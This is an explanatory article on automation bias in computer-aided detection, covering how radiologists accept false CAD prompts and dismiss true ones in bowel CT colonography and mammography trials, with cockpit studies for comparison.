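# Automation bias in prompted decisions: ignoring correct prompts and accepting false ones

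## What a prompt is, and how its user can go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, and to make errors as a result. Researchers studied it first in aircraft cockpits and later in hospitals. It arises in many jobs where a machine marks a place or a case and a person decides what to do about it. For example, pharmacy software flags a pair of drugs, and the pharmacist decides whether to dispense them. The mark or alert is a *prompt*. The *target* is the thing to be found, such as a cancer, a hostile aircraft or a harmful combination of drugs.

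People make two opposite errors with prompts, accepting false ones and dismissing correct ones. Too much trust in machines would explain the first error but does not obviously explain the second, and most of the disagreement in this field starts from that difference.

### A bowel scan with marks on it

CT colonography is an X-ray scan of the large bowel, which a radiologist searches for polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. The search is hard because the bowel is long and winding, a polyp can be anywhere along it, and the radiologist has to examine both flat slices and a three-dimensional view. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious places on medical images. On a bowel scan, it marks shapes that could be polyps. If the radiologist looks at the marks and decides that a polyp is really there, the patient becomes a candidate for colonoscopy, an examination of the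 bowel with a camera.

Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2015), in *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, compared how 26 radiologists read the same 102 scans with and without computer-generated marks. Three other radiologists had already used colonoscopy and tissue reports to determine that 56 of the scans contained polyps and 46 did not. We can call a prompt true or false only by checking it against a reference like this, which a radiologist at work does not have when deciding.

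### The eight outcomes

A place on the scan may or may not hold a target, the machine may or may not mark it, and the user may or may not act, which makes eight combinations.

| Target | Prompt | User | Outcome | Cost on a bowel scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Yes | Acts | Prompted target found | A colonoscopy that the patient needed |
| Present | Yes | Does not act | Dismissed true prompt | A missed polyp, potentially a missed cancer |
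| Present | No | Acts | Unprompted target found | A colonoscopy that the patient needed |
| Present | No | Does not act | Missed unprompted target (an error of omission, if the missing prompt caused the miss) | A missed polyp, potentially a missed cancer |
| Absent | Yes | Acts | Accepted false prompt (an error of commission, if the prompt caused the action) | A needless colonoscopy |
| Absent | Yes | Does not act | Rejected false prompt | Time and attention |
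| Absent | No | Acts | The user's own false alarm | A needless colonoscopy |
| Absent | No | Does not act | Correct pass | None |

People tend to consider a missed polyp worse than a needless colonoscopy. To weigh the two errors, Boone and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which patients and health professionals traded one against the other. On average, participants considered one additional detected polyp worth six additional false positives. For patients alone, the figure was 22, and it rose to 2,250 when the target was a cancer instead of a polyp.

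Rejecting a false prompt does the least harm, but radiologists must do it repeatedly. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention*, a trade-press article on bowel CAD, reports one research group's view that experienced readers are needed mostly for this task. In *Computer Aided Detection*, a review of roughly the first decade of CAD in breast screening, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues suggest that time spent on false prompts leaves less time to search for cancers that have no prompt.

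Users also dismiss correct prompts. AuntMinnie's *Study reveals lesions most likely to be dismissed by VC CAD* describes work presented in 2009 on polyps that detection software marked correctly but radiologists then rejected. According to the report, the software alone quite often did better than the software and the radiologist together.

Some of the names in the table imply a cause that the table alone cannot establish. Radiologists miss polyps without any software, so one who misses an unmarked polyp might have missed it anyway. To find errors of omission, a researcher has to compare people who read with the software to people who read the same cases without it.

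Alberdi and colleagues compared mammogram readers with and without computer-aided detection (CAD), using software from the early 2000s. Among cancer cases where the software had placed no prompt at all, readers with CAD recalled 33% for further tests, and similar readers without CAD recalled 54%. Readers with CAD therefore missed 67% of these cases, but they would probably have missed about 46% without it. The missing prompts plausibly account for the other 21 percentage points, though this is an estimate because the two groups were different people. Accepted false prompts need the same subtraction, since a reader might have found a harmless fold suspicious without the prompt.

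The table describes places on a scan, but most studies count patients, which can hide errors. Suppose a scan has an unmarked polyp on one side of the bowel and a false prompt on the other, and the radiologist misses the polyp but accepts the prompt. The patient goes to colonoscopy, and the study counts the case as a success. Alberdi and colleagues reviewed several thousand reading reports and found that about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer were based on a feature that was not the cancer. The share was the same with and without CAD. Readers in the bowel study also had such lucky hits, about four or five each among the 56 patients with polyps. The number hardly changed with CAD, and Boone and colleagues concluded that lucky hits did not explain the rise in sensitivity.

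### Why most prompts are false when targets are rare

Four measures describe a detector and the cases it works on. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and the detector gives at most one prompt per patient.

- *Prevalence* is the share of cases that contain a target: 100 in 10,000, or 1%.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of real targets found. Let the detector mark 90 of the 100 sick patients, which is 90%.
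- *Specificity* is the share of target-free cases correctly passed. Let the detector pass 8,910 of the 9,900 healthy patients, again 90%.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of prompts that are true. The detector has marked 90 sick patients and 990 healthy ones, so the value is 90 out of 1,080, or about 8%.

Eleven prompts in twelve are false, although the detector is right about nine patients in ten whether they are sick or healthy. The healthy are so numerous that a small error rate among them swamps the true prompts. In general:

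positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Raising the detector's specificity to 99% still leaves 99 false prompts for 90 true ones. Higher prevalence helps far more. With the original detector and a target in 25% of patients, three prompts in four are true. Boone and colleagues assumed this prevalence for polyps among people screened without symptoms. A user's experience of the same software can therefore differ greatly between a clinic full of sick people and a screening programme, or between a laboratory study with many targets and ordinary work. In their 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley observed that the people who set alarms often ignore the base rate of targets when they trade false alarms against misses.

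The absence of a prompt is also informative. In the example, 8,920 patients have no prompt and only 10 of them, about one in 900, are sick. A user who treats "no prompt" as "no disease" will be right almost every time but will miss those 10 patients, for whom an independent check would have mattered.

Alberdi and colleagues argue that when a large share of the prompts are false, the absence of a prompt becomes more informative than its presence. That depends on how the designers have tuned the detector. With sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, a prompt multiplies the odds of disease by nine and its absence divides them by nine, so the two are equally informative. If specificity falls to 50%, a prompt multiplies the odds by only 1.8, while its absence still divides them by five. The early mammography software was closer to this second case. Its designers achieved a reported sensitivity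 of up to 90% by allowing a great many false prompts.

Prevalence also changes how the costs add up. To judge whether CAD did more good than harm, Boone and colleagues used a single score:

net benefit = change in sensitivity + change in specificity × (1/W) × (1 − p)/p

Here p is the prevalence and W is the number of false positives that people would accept for one more true positive. With p at 25% and W at 6, losing one point of specificity cancels half a point of gained sensitivity. With p at 1% and the same W, it cancels more than 16 points, because many more healthy people are exposed to the error for each sick person. If W is 2,250, the figure for cancer, the lost point hardly matters even at 1% prevalence. Judging whether a detector gives too many false prompts therefore requires knowing both how rare the target is and how harmful a miss would be.

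### Second and concurrent reading

The timing of the prompts also matters. In *concurrent reading*, the marks are visible while the radiologist searches. In *second reading*, they appear only after the radiologist has finished a full search without them. *Automatic polyp detection and measurement with computed tomographic colonography* makes this distinction in the same terms for bowel software.

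Concurrent reading lets the user skip the unmarked parts. Boone and colleagues analysed data in which inexperienced radiologists took 11.2 minutes per scan unaided and 8.9 minutes with concurrent prompts. The researchers raise the possibility that these radiologists paid less attention to the unmarked bowel. Experienced radiologists slowed down slightly, from 7.9 minutes to 8.7.

Alberdi and colleagues doubt that second reading fully protects against errors of omission. A missing prompt can do no harm if the radiologist searches fully first and afterwards only adds findings. But a reader who knows that prompts are coming may let a doubtful feature go on the first pass, expecting the software to mark it if it matters. If the software fails to mark it, a patient whom the reader would have recalled without CAD goes home, even though the reader has broken no rule and changed no decision.

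### What "automation bias" covers

The term "automation bias" originally had a narrow meaning. In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline-style cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used it for errors of omission and commission that come from treating automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Skitka defines both errors in *Automation*, a report for NASA. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. They make an error of commission when they follow an automated directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it.

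The definition of an error of commission is easier to apply in a cockpit than to the reading of a scan. In Skitka's simulation, the participants knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not, so anyone who followed the aid when the gauges contradicted it had clearly made a mistake. A radiologist has no such gauge, only the image and the marks on it. Alberdi and colleagues quote one mammogram reader as saying, "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". After seeing the prompt, this reader leaned towards recall. The recall could find a cancer or be an error of commission, and the reader's reasoning would be the same in both cases.

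Parasuraman and Riley instead distinguished *misuse*, over-reliance on automation that can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions, from *disuse*, the neglect or under-use of automation, which they said is commonly caused by false alarms. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) used the same terms in *A Framework of Automation Use*. Under this scheme, errors of omission and commission are misuse, while dismissing a true prompt is disuse, which is close to the opposite of automation bias in the strict sense.

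Much later writing does not keep that distinction clear. Alberdi and colleagues apply "automation bias" to a range of changes in how readers behave with CAD, including mistakes that follow correct prompts, because they care about any error that a person makes with the machine and would not have made without it. Writers on AI policy tend to use the term only for over-reliance. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a Georgetown University research centre, uses it to mean excessive reliance on AI systems and says that the resulting harms range from false legal accusations to death.

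The broad usage has a real cost, because it puts one label on errors that may need opposite remedies. If radiologists dismiss true prompts because they distrust the software, a warning against over-reliance could make things worse. But "disuse" is not a neutral word either. It suggests that the user neglected the warning, whereas a radiologist may have studied the marked spot carefully and taken the polyp for a fold. (The psychologist Neville Moray raised a similar complaint about "complacency", another common word in this literature, which puts the fault in the operator when it often lies in the tool.)

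From here on, "automation bias" means only the errors of omission and commission that people make because they rely on the machine. A "dismissed true prompt" is a correct prompt that the user did not act on, for whatever reason. "Disuse" means only the neglect of correct warnings.

There are three competing explanations for these errors. The first is deference, where people leave part of the judgement to the machine, so they accept its false prompts and search less carefully where it has marked nothing. The second is distrust, where people see so many false prompts that they start to dismiss true ones too. The third is that the evidence itself is weak, because rare targets look much like harmless things, so even a careful person with a sensible threshold for reporting a target will accept some false prompts and dismiss some true ones.

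## Halligan's 2011 trial and how prompts change the final decision

All three explanations predict that people will sometimes accept false prompts and sometimes dismiss true ones, so examples of either error cannot show which explanation is right. The rates at which radiologists act on true and false prompts are more useful. Radiologists who simply defer to the software would act on a large share of its prompts, true or false, and those who simply distrust it would act on few of either. If the evidence is weak, radiologists would act on true prompts more often than on false ones but still dismiss many true ones.

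In 2011 the radiologist Steve Halligan, of University College London, and his colleagues published a trial of bowel CAD from which we can estimate the rates of ignoring correct prompts and accepting false ones. The software dates from about 2010, so these estimates apply to an older generation of detectors.

### Three readings of every scan

The same group had earlier tested radiologists who knew CT but had no special expertise in reading the bowel. In *Computed tomographic colonography* (2006), Halligan, Altman and colleagues had ten of these radiologists read the scans of 107 patients without software and then, two months later, read them again with concurrent prompts. With prompts they found 12 more polyps each on average, and they were significantly more likely to find a small or medium polyp if the software had marked it. Even with prompts, they found only about half of the polyps of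 10 mm or more.

Some of that improvement could be practice, since a beginner who has just read 107 scans may read the next ones better. (The published accounts disagree about this. Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014), in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, reanalysed the data and describe the order of the two readings as random.)

For the 2011 trial, the researchers recruited 16 radiologists who had already read an average of 264 bowel scans each, with a range of 50 to more than 1,000. Of the 112 patients, 56 had a total of 132 polyps and 56 had none. Each radiologist read every scan once unaided, once with second-read CAD and once with concurrent CAD. The researchers randomised the order of conditions and cases, and left at least a month between readings of the same scan. The radiologists did not know what share of the patients had polyps. Medicsight, the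 company that made the software, ran the trial.

The table gives the change from unaided reading in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Second reading | Concurrent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, patients with any polyp | +7.0 (4.0 to 9.8) | +4.5 (0.8 to 8.2) |
| Specificity, patients without polyps | −2.5 (−5.2 to 0.1) | −2.2 (−4.6 to 0.2) |
| Sensitivity, polyps of 6 mm or more | +9.1 (3.8 to 13.8) | +3.0 (−2.1 to 8.7) |
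| Sensitivity, polyps of 5 mm or less | +5.8 (2.3 to 9.7) | +4.8 (1.5 to 8.7) |

The two patient rows are the trial's own results. The two polyp rows come from Boone and colleagues, who reanalysed 102 of the 112 cases. The ten patients they left out had no polyps, so the polyp rows still cover all 132 polyps in the trial.

The changes affect only a few patients. Boone and colleagues put unaided sensitivity at 57.5%, so the average radiologist missed about 24 of the 56 patients with polyps. With second-read CAD, the radiologist caught about four of them but also sent one or two more healthy patients for colonoscopy.

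These averages also hide large differences between readers. Mallett and colleagues picked five of the ten readers from the 2006 study to illustrate a statistical problem, so these five may not be typical. With prompts, three of them gained 21 or 22 points of sensitivity and lost 8 to 15 points of specificity. Another gained no sensitivity. Some radiologists in the 2011 trial also got no benefit, and the researchers called the reason "obscure".

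### The right patient for the wrong lesion

Patient counts can hide missed polyps. In the 2006 study, as Mallett and colleagues explain, a patient with polyps counted as detected if the radiologist reported any polyp, real or not. This scoring rule makes clinical sense because the doctor who does the colonoscopy examines the whole bowel and removes any polyps there.

The rule is less helpful for studying prompts. If a radiologist dismisses the correct mark on a patient's only polyp and accepts a false mark elsewhere, those two errors appear as one success in the patient-level results.

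Boone and colleagues counted 4.3 such lucky hits per experienced reader without CAD and 3.9 with concurrent CAD. For the beginners, the count rose from 4.3 to 5.0. Unaided, the experienced readers found about 32 of the 56 patients, so roughly one in eight of their successes rested on something that was not a polyp. For the beginners, it was about one in five.

Removing these cases changes the benefit of concurrent CAD only slightly. The gain goes from 2.6 to 3.0 extra patients for experienced readers and from 7.9 to 7.2 for beginners. But lucky hits make the patient figures a poor guide to what happened to each prompt.

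Patients with several polyps cause a similar problem. The 56 patients averaged more than two polyps each, and a radiologist who found one got full credit for the patient, even after dismissing correct prompts on the others. Giving full credit for one polyp is one reason the experienced readers' unaided sensitivity was 57.5% for patients but only 30.3% for individual polyps. To estimate how many prompts the radiologists accepted, we have to count polyps rather than patients.

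### How many true prompts the radiologists took up

The trial's published summary gives no count of dismissed true prompts, and neither do Boone and colleagues. Such a count would have been difficult because radiologists recorded what they believed were polyps, not the prompts they looked at and rejected. In the 2006 study, the researchers asked for low confidence scores on things that were probably not polyps. But according to Mallett and colleagues, the radiologists scored only what they took for polyps, because even a normal bowel contains too many suspicious shapes to score them all.

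We can still estimate the number from the totals, starting with what the software marked when it ran alone. AuntMinnieEurope's *Second-reader CAD improves VC sensitivity*, a trade-press account of the trial, reports that the software marked 69 of the 132 polyps, including 40 of the 56 that were at least 6 mm and 14 of the 15 that were at least 10 mm. By subtraction, it marked 26 of the 41 medium polyps (63%) and 29 of the 76 small ones (38%).

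The same article says that the software correctly identified polyps in 40 of the 56 *patients* who had them, which is the same fraction it gives for polyps. Boone and colleagues' breakdown by size confirms that there were 56 polyps of 6 mm or more (15 large and 41 medium), but it does not confirm the figure for patients. That figure could be right by coincidence, or the writer could have copied it from the wrong line. The article also gives the radiologists' average experience as 64 scans, but the individual totals that Boone and colleagues list average 264. The calculation below needs only the figure for polyps.

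For polyps of 6 mm or more, it goes as follows.

1. Unaided, the radiologists found 51.0% of the 56 polyps. They missed 49.0%, or about 27 polyps each.
2. The software marked 40 of the 56, or 71.4%. Assume that it was just as likely to mark a polyp that the radiologist had missed as one that the radiologist had found. It then marked 0.490 × 0.714 = 35.0% of all the polyps where a prompt could help, which is about 20 polyps.
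3. With second-read CAD, the radiologists found 60.1%. The gain is 9.1 percentage points, or about five polyps.
4. The share of useful prompts that they took up is 9.1 ÷ 35.0, or 26%.

So the average radiologist was shown about 20 polyps that he or she would otherwise have missed, accepted about five and dismissed about 15.

Step 2 assumes that the software and the radiologist miss polyps independently. Two extreme cases show how much the result depends on this assumption. If the software marked every polyp that the radiologist missed, useful prompts covered 49.0% of polyps, and the radiologist took up 9.1 ÷ 49.0, or 19%, of those prompts. If the radiologist also missed every polyp that the software failed to mark (28.6%), useful prompts covered only 49.0 − 28.6 = 20.4% of polyps, and the radiologist took up 9.1 ÷ 20.4, or 45%, of them.

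The radiologists probably acted on more than 26% of the useful prompts, because some polyps are hard for both radiologists and software to find. Both did much worse on small polyps than on larger ones, and both probably also do worse on flat or half-hidden polyps of any given size. If they tend to miss the same polyps, the software gave fewer useful prompts than it would have if their misses were independent, and the radiologists acted on a larger share of them.

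For polyps of 5 mm or less, the same calculation shows that the radiologists acted on a smaller share of the useful prompts, about 18%, with a possible range of 15% to 25%. They found 15.3% of these polyps unaided and 21.1% with second-read CAD, while the software marked 38%. Some of the dismissals may have been deliberate, since radiologists differ over whether such tiny polyps are worth reporting, although the researchers had asked them to report polyps of any size.

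### What could make the estimate wrong

The biggest doubt is that radiologists might have found some polyps just by looking at the scan again, even without prompts, but the calculation counts all of these as due to the prompts. If, hypothetically, 2 of the 9.1 points came from looking again, the rate would fall from 26% to 20%. Measuring this effect would have required a fourth condition in which the radiologists looked twice without any software.

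The calculation could also err in the other direction, because it assumes that the first search in second reading was as good as a fully unaided reading. If the radiologists searched less carefully because they knew that prompts were coming, they had more misses to recover, and they accepted more prompts than the net gain suggests. This did not inflate the trial's measure of benefit, because the trial compared second reading with a separate unaided session. *CT colonography*, an earlier study by Taylor, Charman and colleagues, used the unaided first half of a second reading as its baseline, which makes the software look better than it is if radiologists search less carefully during that half.

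The 9.1-point gain is also statistically uncertain. Its interval runs from 3.8 to 13.8 points, which gives acceptance rates from 11% to 39% if the radiologists' misses were independent of the software's. The radiologists accepted more than half of the useful prompts only if the true gain was above 10 points and the overlap between their misses and the software's was close to its maximum. They therefore most likely dismissed most of the useful prompts, though the data don't strictly prove it.

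Other radiologists, using different software, did better in a prospective study of more than 600 people by Daniele Regge's team in Italy, which Ridley reports in *CAD helps detect smaller lesions on CT colonography*. With CAD, experienced readers' sensitivity for polyps of 6 to 9 mm rose from 65.4% to 76.9%. The gain equals about a third of the 34.6% of polyps they had missed. Assuming again that the prompts caused the gain, the readers must have acted on at least that share of the useful prompts, even if the software marked all the missed polyps. The 26% from Halligan's trial is best treated as specific to its software and its radiologists.

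### How many false prompts they accepted

The software placed an average of 13.6 false prompts per patient across the face-up and face-down scans combined, or about 760 for the 56 patients without polyps. With second-read CAD, specificity fell by 2.5 percentage points, which is equivalent to 1.4 of those 56 patients. If each additional false positive came from accepting one false prompt, the average radiologist accepted about one false prompt in 540, or 0.2%.

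This figure is rougher than the one for true prompts, for several reasons:

- It counts patients, so a radiologist who accepted three false prompts in one healthy patient appears to have accepted only one.
- Unaided, the radiologists already reported polyps in about 9% of healthy patients. Accepting a false prompt in one of those patients changed nothing in the results.
- The software may have marked the same fold on both scans of a patient, so there may have been fewer than 760 separate places to judge.
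- The average of 13.6 covers all 112 patients, and those without polyps may have had somewhat more or fewer.

None of these would eliminate the difference. Even with half as many false prompts and twice as many of them accepted, the rate would still be below 1%, compared with roughly 26% for useful true prompts on polyps of 6 mm or more.

So the radiologists could tell true prompts from false ones, even for polyps they had missed on their own. Simple deference doesn't easily explain this, because people who accept a mark just because the software made it should accept true and false marks at similar rates. Neither does simple distrust, because someone who ignores marks without looking at them can't favour the true ones. Milder versions of both could still have influenced decisions. A radiologist might look at each marked place but require slightly less evidence because the software had marked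 it, or slightly more after dismissing a dozen false marks on the same patient.

Across the 112 patients, each radiologist saw about 1,500 false prompts and perhaps 44 true prompts on polyps that he or she had missed, most of them small, so about one prompt in 35 was useful. With these prompts, each radiologist recovered nine or ten polyps, or one for roughly every 160 false prompts. Half of the patients in the trial had polyps, a share the researchers chose to maximize statistical power. If fewer patients had polyps, useful prompts would be even rarer.

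### Why concurrent prompts helped less

The radiologists gained less from the same software when its marks were visible from the start. For polyps of 6 mm or more, the gain was 3.0 points with concurrent reading and 9.1 with second reading, a difference of three or four polyps per radiologist. For patients, the difference was smaller, 2.5 points or about 1.4 patients, and the two confidence intervals overlap heavily. The researchers concluded that concurrent CAD was less effective, which is probably right for the larger polyps, but the evidence for patients is weaker. In a smaller study, Taylor and colleagues had also found better odds of detection with second reading. Boone and colleagues cite another study, with seven moderately experienced readers, in which both methods significantly improved performance.

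Taylor and colleagues looked at the polyps that at least one reader had found unaided and then missed with concurrent prompts. According to AuntMinnie, the software had correctly marked 68% of these polyps and left 32% unmarked, so in most cases the reader passed over a polyp with a mark on it. The unmarked polyps are candidates for errors of omission in the strict sense. They fit the neglect of unmarked bowel that Taylor and colleagues suspected, and that Boone and colleagues suspected in the beginners.

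Neglect of the unmarked bowel cannot explain those cases. Some may be chance, because a radiologist who reads the same difficult scan twice will not find exactly the same polyps each time. In others, the reader may have judged the polyp differently when it was one of many marks.

Haste also doesn't explain the experienced readers' results in Halligan's trial very well, since they took slightly longer with concurrent prompts than without. They may have spent the extra time on false prompts and had less attention left for the rest of the bowel, but reading times alone cannot confirm this.

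Halligan and others later used eye tracking to see where readers look. According to AuntMinnieEurope, 42 readers watched 15 short videos that moved through the inside of a bowel, once with CAD marks and once without. Each video contained one polyp. With marks, the readers' eyes reached the polyp after 0.48 seconds instead of 0.58, and they identified 87% of the polyps instead of 74%. The marks also held the attention of inexperienced readers for longer. Because a polyp is on the screen only briefly in a moving view, a reader who is studying a mark may miss an unmarked polyp beside it. The experiment could not test this because no video had a second polyp, and the researchers raised it as a question for later work.

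The net gain of 3.0 points could therefore have two explanations. The radiologists may have accepted fewer of the useful prompts when they saw them during the search, or they may have accepted as many as in second reading but missed about three polyps that they would have found on their own. Only a record of what each radiologist did at each mark could show which happened.

Medicsight sold the software for second reading. *COLONCAD API 3.1*, a summary the company filed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes it as an aid for radiologists "after they have made an initial review of all the CTC image data". According to AuntMinnie's *FDA clears Medicsight's ColonCAD*, the company supported its application with a trial in which 15 radiologists each read 112 cases with and without the software. Halligan's trial had the same number of cases and one more reader, but it is unclear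 from the announcement whether the two trials were the same.

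## The view that people defer to the machine

Halligan's radiologists accepted roughly one false prompt in 540, so they clearly did not treat the software's marks as final. Users may still defer in a milder way, judging for themselves but searching less carefully where the machine has marked nothing and requiring a little less evidence where it has marked something. If so, they should do worst on real targets that the machine fails to mark, because a false mark at least makes them look at the marked spot, whereas nothing directs them to an unmarked target.

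A useful test of this view compares people with and without the machine on the cases it got wrong. Average accuracy is a poor test because a machine that is usually right can raise the average and still make its users worse at catching its mistakes.

### Students and pilots in simulated flights

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made this comparison with 80 student volunteers and a basic flight simulator. Half flew with an automated aid and the other half had only the flight instruments, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

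When the aid worked, the students who had it gave more correct responses than those without it, according to the summary by Alberdi and colleagues. When it failed, they made more errors. Aviation Today reports that their response rate was far lower than that of the students who relied on the instruments alone. Many followed the aid even when it contradicted the instruments, which they knew to be more reliable.

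This experiment is the cleanest evidence for deference because it leaves little room for other explanations. The students with the aid could see everything the others could see. Weak evidence can't explain their errors, since the correct answer was on the instruments and the other group found it there. Distrust can't explain them either, because a student who distrusted the aid would have checked the instruments. One remaining doubt is that students with nothing at stake may check less than people whose jobs depend on the answer.

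Professional pilots made similar errors, though. In the 1998 cockpit study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with electronic "glass" cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make errors of omission and commission. The researchers tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of group, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the fact, and it may simply mean that careful pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments.

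When explaining their decisions, the pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they had expected but that had not been there. In any later study that asks users how they treated a machine's advice, a person who deferred to it may therefore sincerely report having checked it.

### A breast-screening trial with no average effect

Mammography is a harder test for the deference view because the reader has no reliable gauge to check. The main evidence comes from a trial funded by the UK's Health Technology Assessment programme to find out whether less qualified readers using computer-aided detection (CAD) could replace a radiologist as the second reader. Thirty radiologists and 20 other trained readers each read 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with CAD and once without. On average, the CAD software, R2 ImageChecker, a market leader in the early 2000s, made no significant difference to sensitivity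 or specificity.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) re-examined individual decisions from the trial. In about 28% of cases, the same reader had given different answers about the same mammogram with and without CAD. Most of these differences involved healthy women about whom the reader had been unsure without CAD, and with CAD readers moved closer to "no recall". The researchers suspected that readers were taking the absence of prompts as reassurance, which the software was not designed to provide.

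That result is weaker than it looks. An unsure answer about a healthy woman has more room to improve than to get worse, so such answers would probably improve somewhat on another reading, with or without software. The researchers could not rule out random variation.

A later analysis of the same trial is harder to dismiss in this way. The team defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who got it wrong, and found that CAD tended to make easy cancers easier and difficult cancers more difficult. Chance alone would have the opposite effect, because cancers that happened to look unusually difficult in one set of readings should look a little easier in the next.

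Alberdi and colleagues also inferred that the extra misses on difficult cancers came from the more sensitive readers, because the less sensitive readers rarely recognised these cancers even without CAD. The software had plausibly marked these cancers wrongly or not at all. The less sensitive readers detected more of the easy cancers with CAD. These gains and losses cancelled out in this sample of cases, which would explain why the trial found no average effect. But the analysis was exploratory, and a different mix of readers and cancers could have produced a net benefit or a net harm.

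### Cancers that the software missed

The trial contained only about 16 cancers that the software had missed. To study more of them, Alberdi's team assembled a new set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers. The software had correctly marked only 10 of the cancers, had marked only the wrong places in 11, and had placed no marks in the other nine. Twenty readers from the original trial read the set with CAD. The researchers did not tell them that the software would perform much worse this time.

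The readers caught so few cancers that the team needed to know whether the software or the difficulty of the cases was responsible. The team therefore recruited 19 other readers to read the same cases without CAD. The table shows what share of the decisions in each group were to recall the patient.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
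| Cancer, marks only in the wrong places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, at least one mark | 12 | 8% | 13% |
| No cancer, no marks | 18 | 6% | 12% |

Overall sensitivity was 52% with CAD and 68% without. The team's later review gives 61% and 73% because it leaves out six of the 30 cancers. Six experienced readers who knew the answers examined all 30, and the team decided from their judgements that these cancers were probably impossible to see on a mammogram.

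The exclusion also changes the figures for cancers without any mark, from 21% and 46% to 33% and 54%. Four of the six excluded cancers belonged to this group, so the often-quoted comparison of 33% with 54% is based on only five mammograms. The difference between the two groups of readers is highly statistically significant, but five cancers are weak evidence for a claim about unmarked cancers in general.

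The researchers also did not assign readers to the two groups at random, though they would have preferred to. They planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The groups had similar experience, but the group with CAD included twelve radiologists and one breast clinician, while the group without it included six of each.

The table gives some reason to worry about this. Readers with CAD recalled fewer patients in every row, including women whose cancers the software had marked correctly. The rows are easier to compare as odds. After the exclusion, the odds of recall for cancers with no mark were 2.4 times as high without CAD as with it. The ratio was 2.1 both for correctly marked cancers and for healthy women with no marks. If missing prompts were the main cause, the ratio for unmarked cancers should be much larger than the ratio for correctly marked ones.

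The readers without CAD may simply have been quicker to recall patients. Alternatively, having CAD may have made the other readers stricter on all cases, perhaps because they expected the software to settle doubtful ones. That would still be a form of deference, but not the specific one in which readers miss a cancer because its prompt is missing. So the 21-point difference for unmarked cancers probably includes a general difference in willingness to recall, and the part due to the missing prompts may be much smaller. (Without the exclusion, the ratio for unmarked cancers rises to 3.2, but the increase comes from cancers that the experienced readers thought nobody could see.)

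The questionnaires also support the deference view, but in a different way. Only ten of the 20 readers with CAD filled them in. Four of the ten thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the original trial, when it had missed about twice that proportion. Five found the prompts more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting. The software had failed on two thirds of the cancers these readers saw, and many of them had not noticed. Nobody told them which cases they had got wrong, so they had no easy way to find out. Radiologists in a screening programme may also wait a year or more to learn that a woman they cleared had cancer.

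### The same readers with and without prompts

Comparing readers with themselves avoids the problem of unequal groups. In 2008, Alberdi's team returned to the original UK trial, in which every reader had seen every case with and without prompts, and extracted 5,839 handwritten reports on 59 of the cancer cases. The reports recorded which features of the mammogram each reader marked and how suspicious they found them, so the team could study responses to individual prompts instead of decisions about whole patients.

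Readers were more likely to examine a cancer that the software had marked when they could see the prompt, as the designers intended. They were also more likely to judge it malignant. Cancers that the software had not marked fared worse with CAD than without it, since readers were less likely to detect them or to consider them malignant. And when the software marked something harmless, readers were more likely to classify it as cancer. This last effect was larger than the corresponding effect of true prompts. (AuntMinnieEurope, reporting the conference talk, has readers marking unprompted areas more often with CAD, but the team's own published account gives the opposite result.)

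This is what we would expect if readers deferred mildly to the machine. Prompts raised their suspicion whether the prompts were true or false, and the absence of a prompt lowered it. Unlike the 2004 comparison, this one can't be explained by one group of readers being stricter than another.

The result for false prompts seems to conflict with the bowel trial, where radiologists rejected almost all of them. The mammography software placed about two marks per case, while the bowel software placed 13.6 false ones per patient, so each mark on a mammogram may have influenced readers more. The two analyses also measure different things. A reader may become more suspicious of many marked features without reporting more than a few of them, so the size of the increase is a poor guide to the share of false prompts that readers finally accepted.

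Lucky hits, in which the reader recalled a cancer case because of a harmless feature, made up about 13.5% of cancer recalls both with and without CAD, so their share does not support the deference view. False prompts could still have made readers more suspicious without changing that share, because the researchers counted a recall as correct if the reader had also identified the cancer.

When the results were presented, a radiologist in the audience objected to treating increased suspicion as a side effect. Raising suspicion of a marked lesion, he said, "is exactly what CAD is for". He had a point about true prompts. A mark from a detector that is right more often than chance is evidence, and a reader can reasonably give it some weight. But in this trial, false prompts had a stronger effect on suspicion than true ones. Part of the difference may be a ceiling effect, since readers already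 find many true cancers suspicious and a prompt can't add much.

Other researchers reached similar conclusions. Alberdi and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Taplin's team, in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, with and without CAD. With CAD, they detected more of the visible cancers that the software had marked and fewer of those it had not. They were also less likely to judge a visible mass to be cancer if it had no prompt. The radiologists correctly cleared more healthy women with CAD, which fits the idea that the absence of prompts reassured them.

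In work published in 2001 and 2004, Zheng's team controlled the prompts that seven radiologists saw while reading digitised mammograms. The radiologists read under five conditions, one without prompts and four with prompts that missed cancers and marked healthy areas at different rates. When the prompts were less accurate, the radiologists missed significantly more cancers in the unmarked areas. Because the researchers chose which prompts to show, the prompts must have caused the difference.

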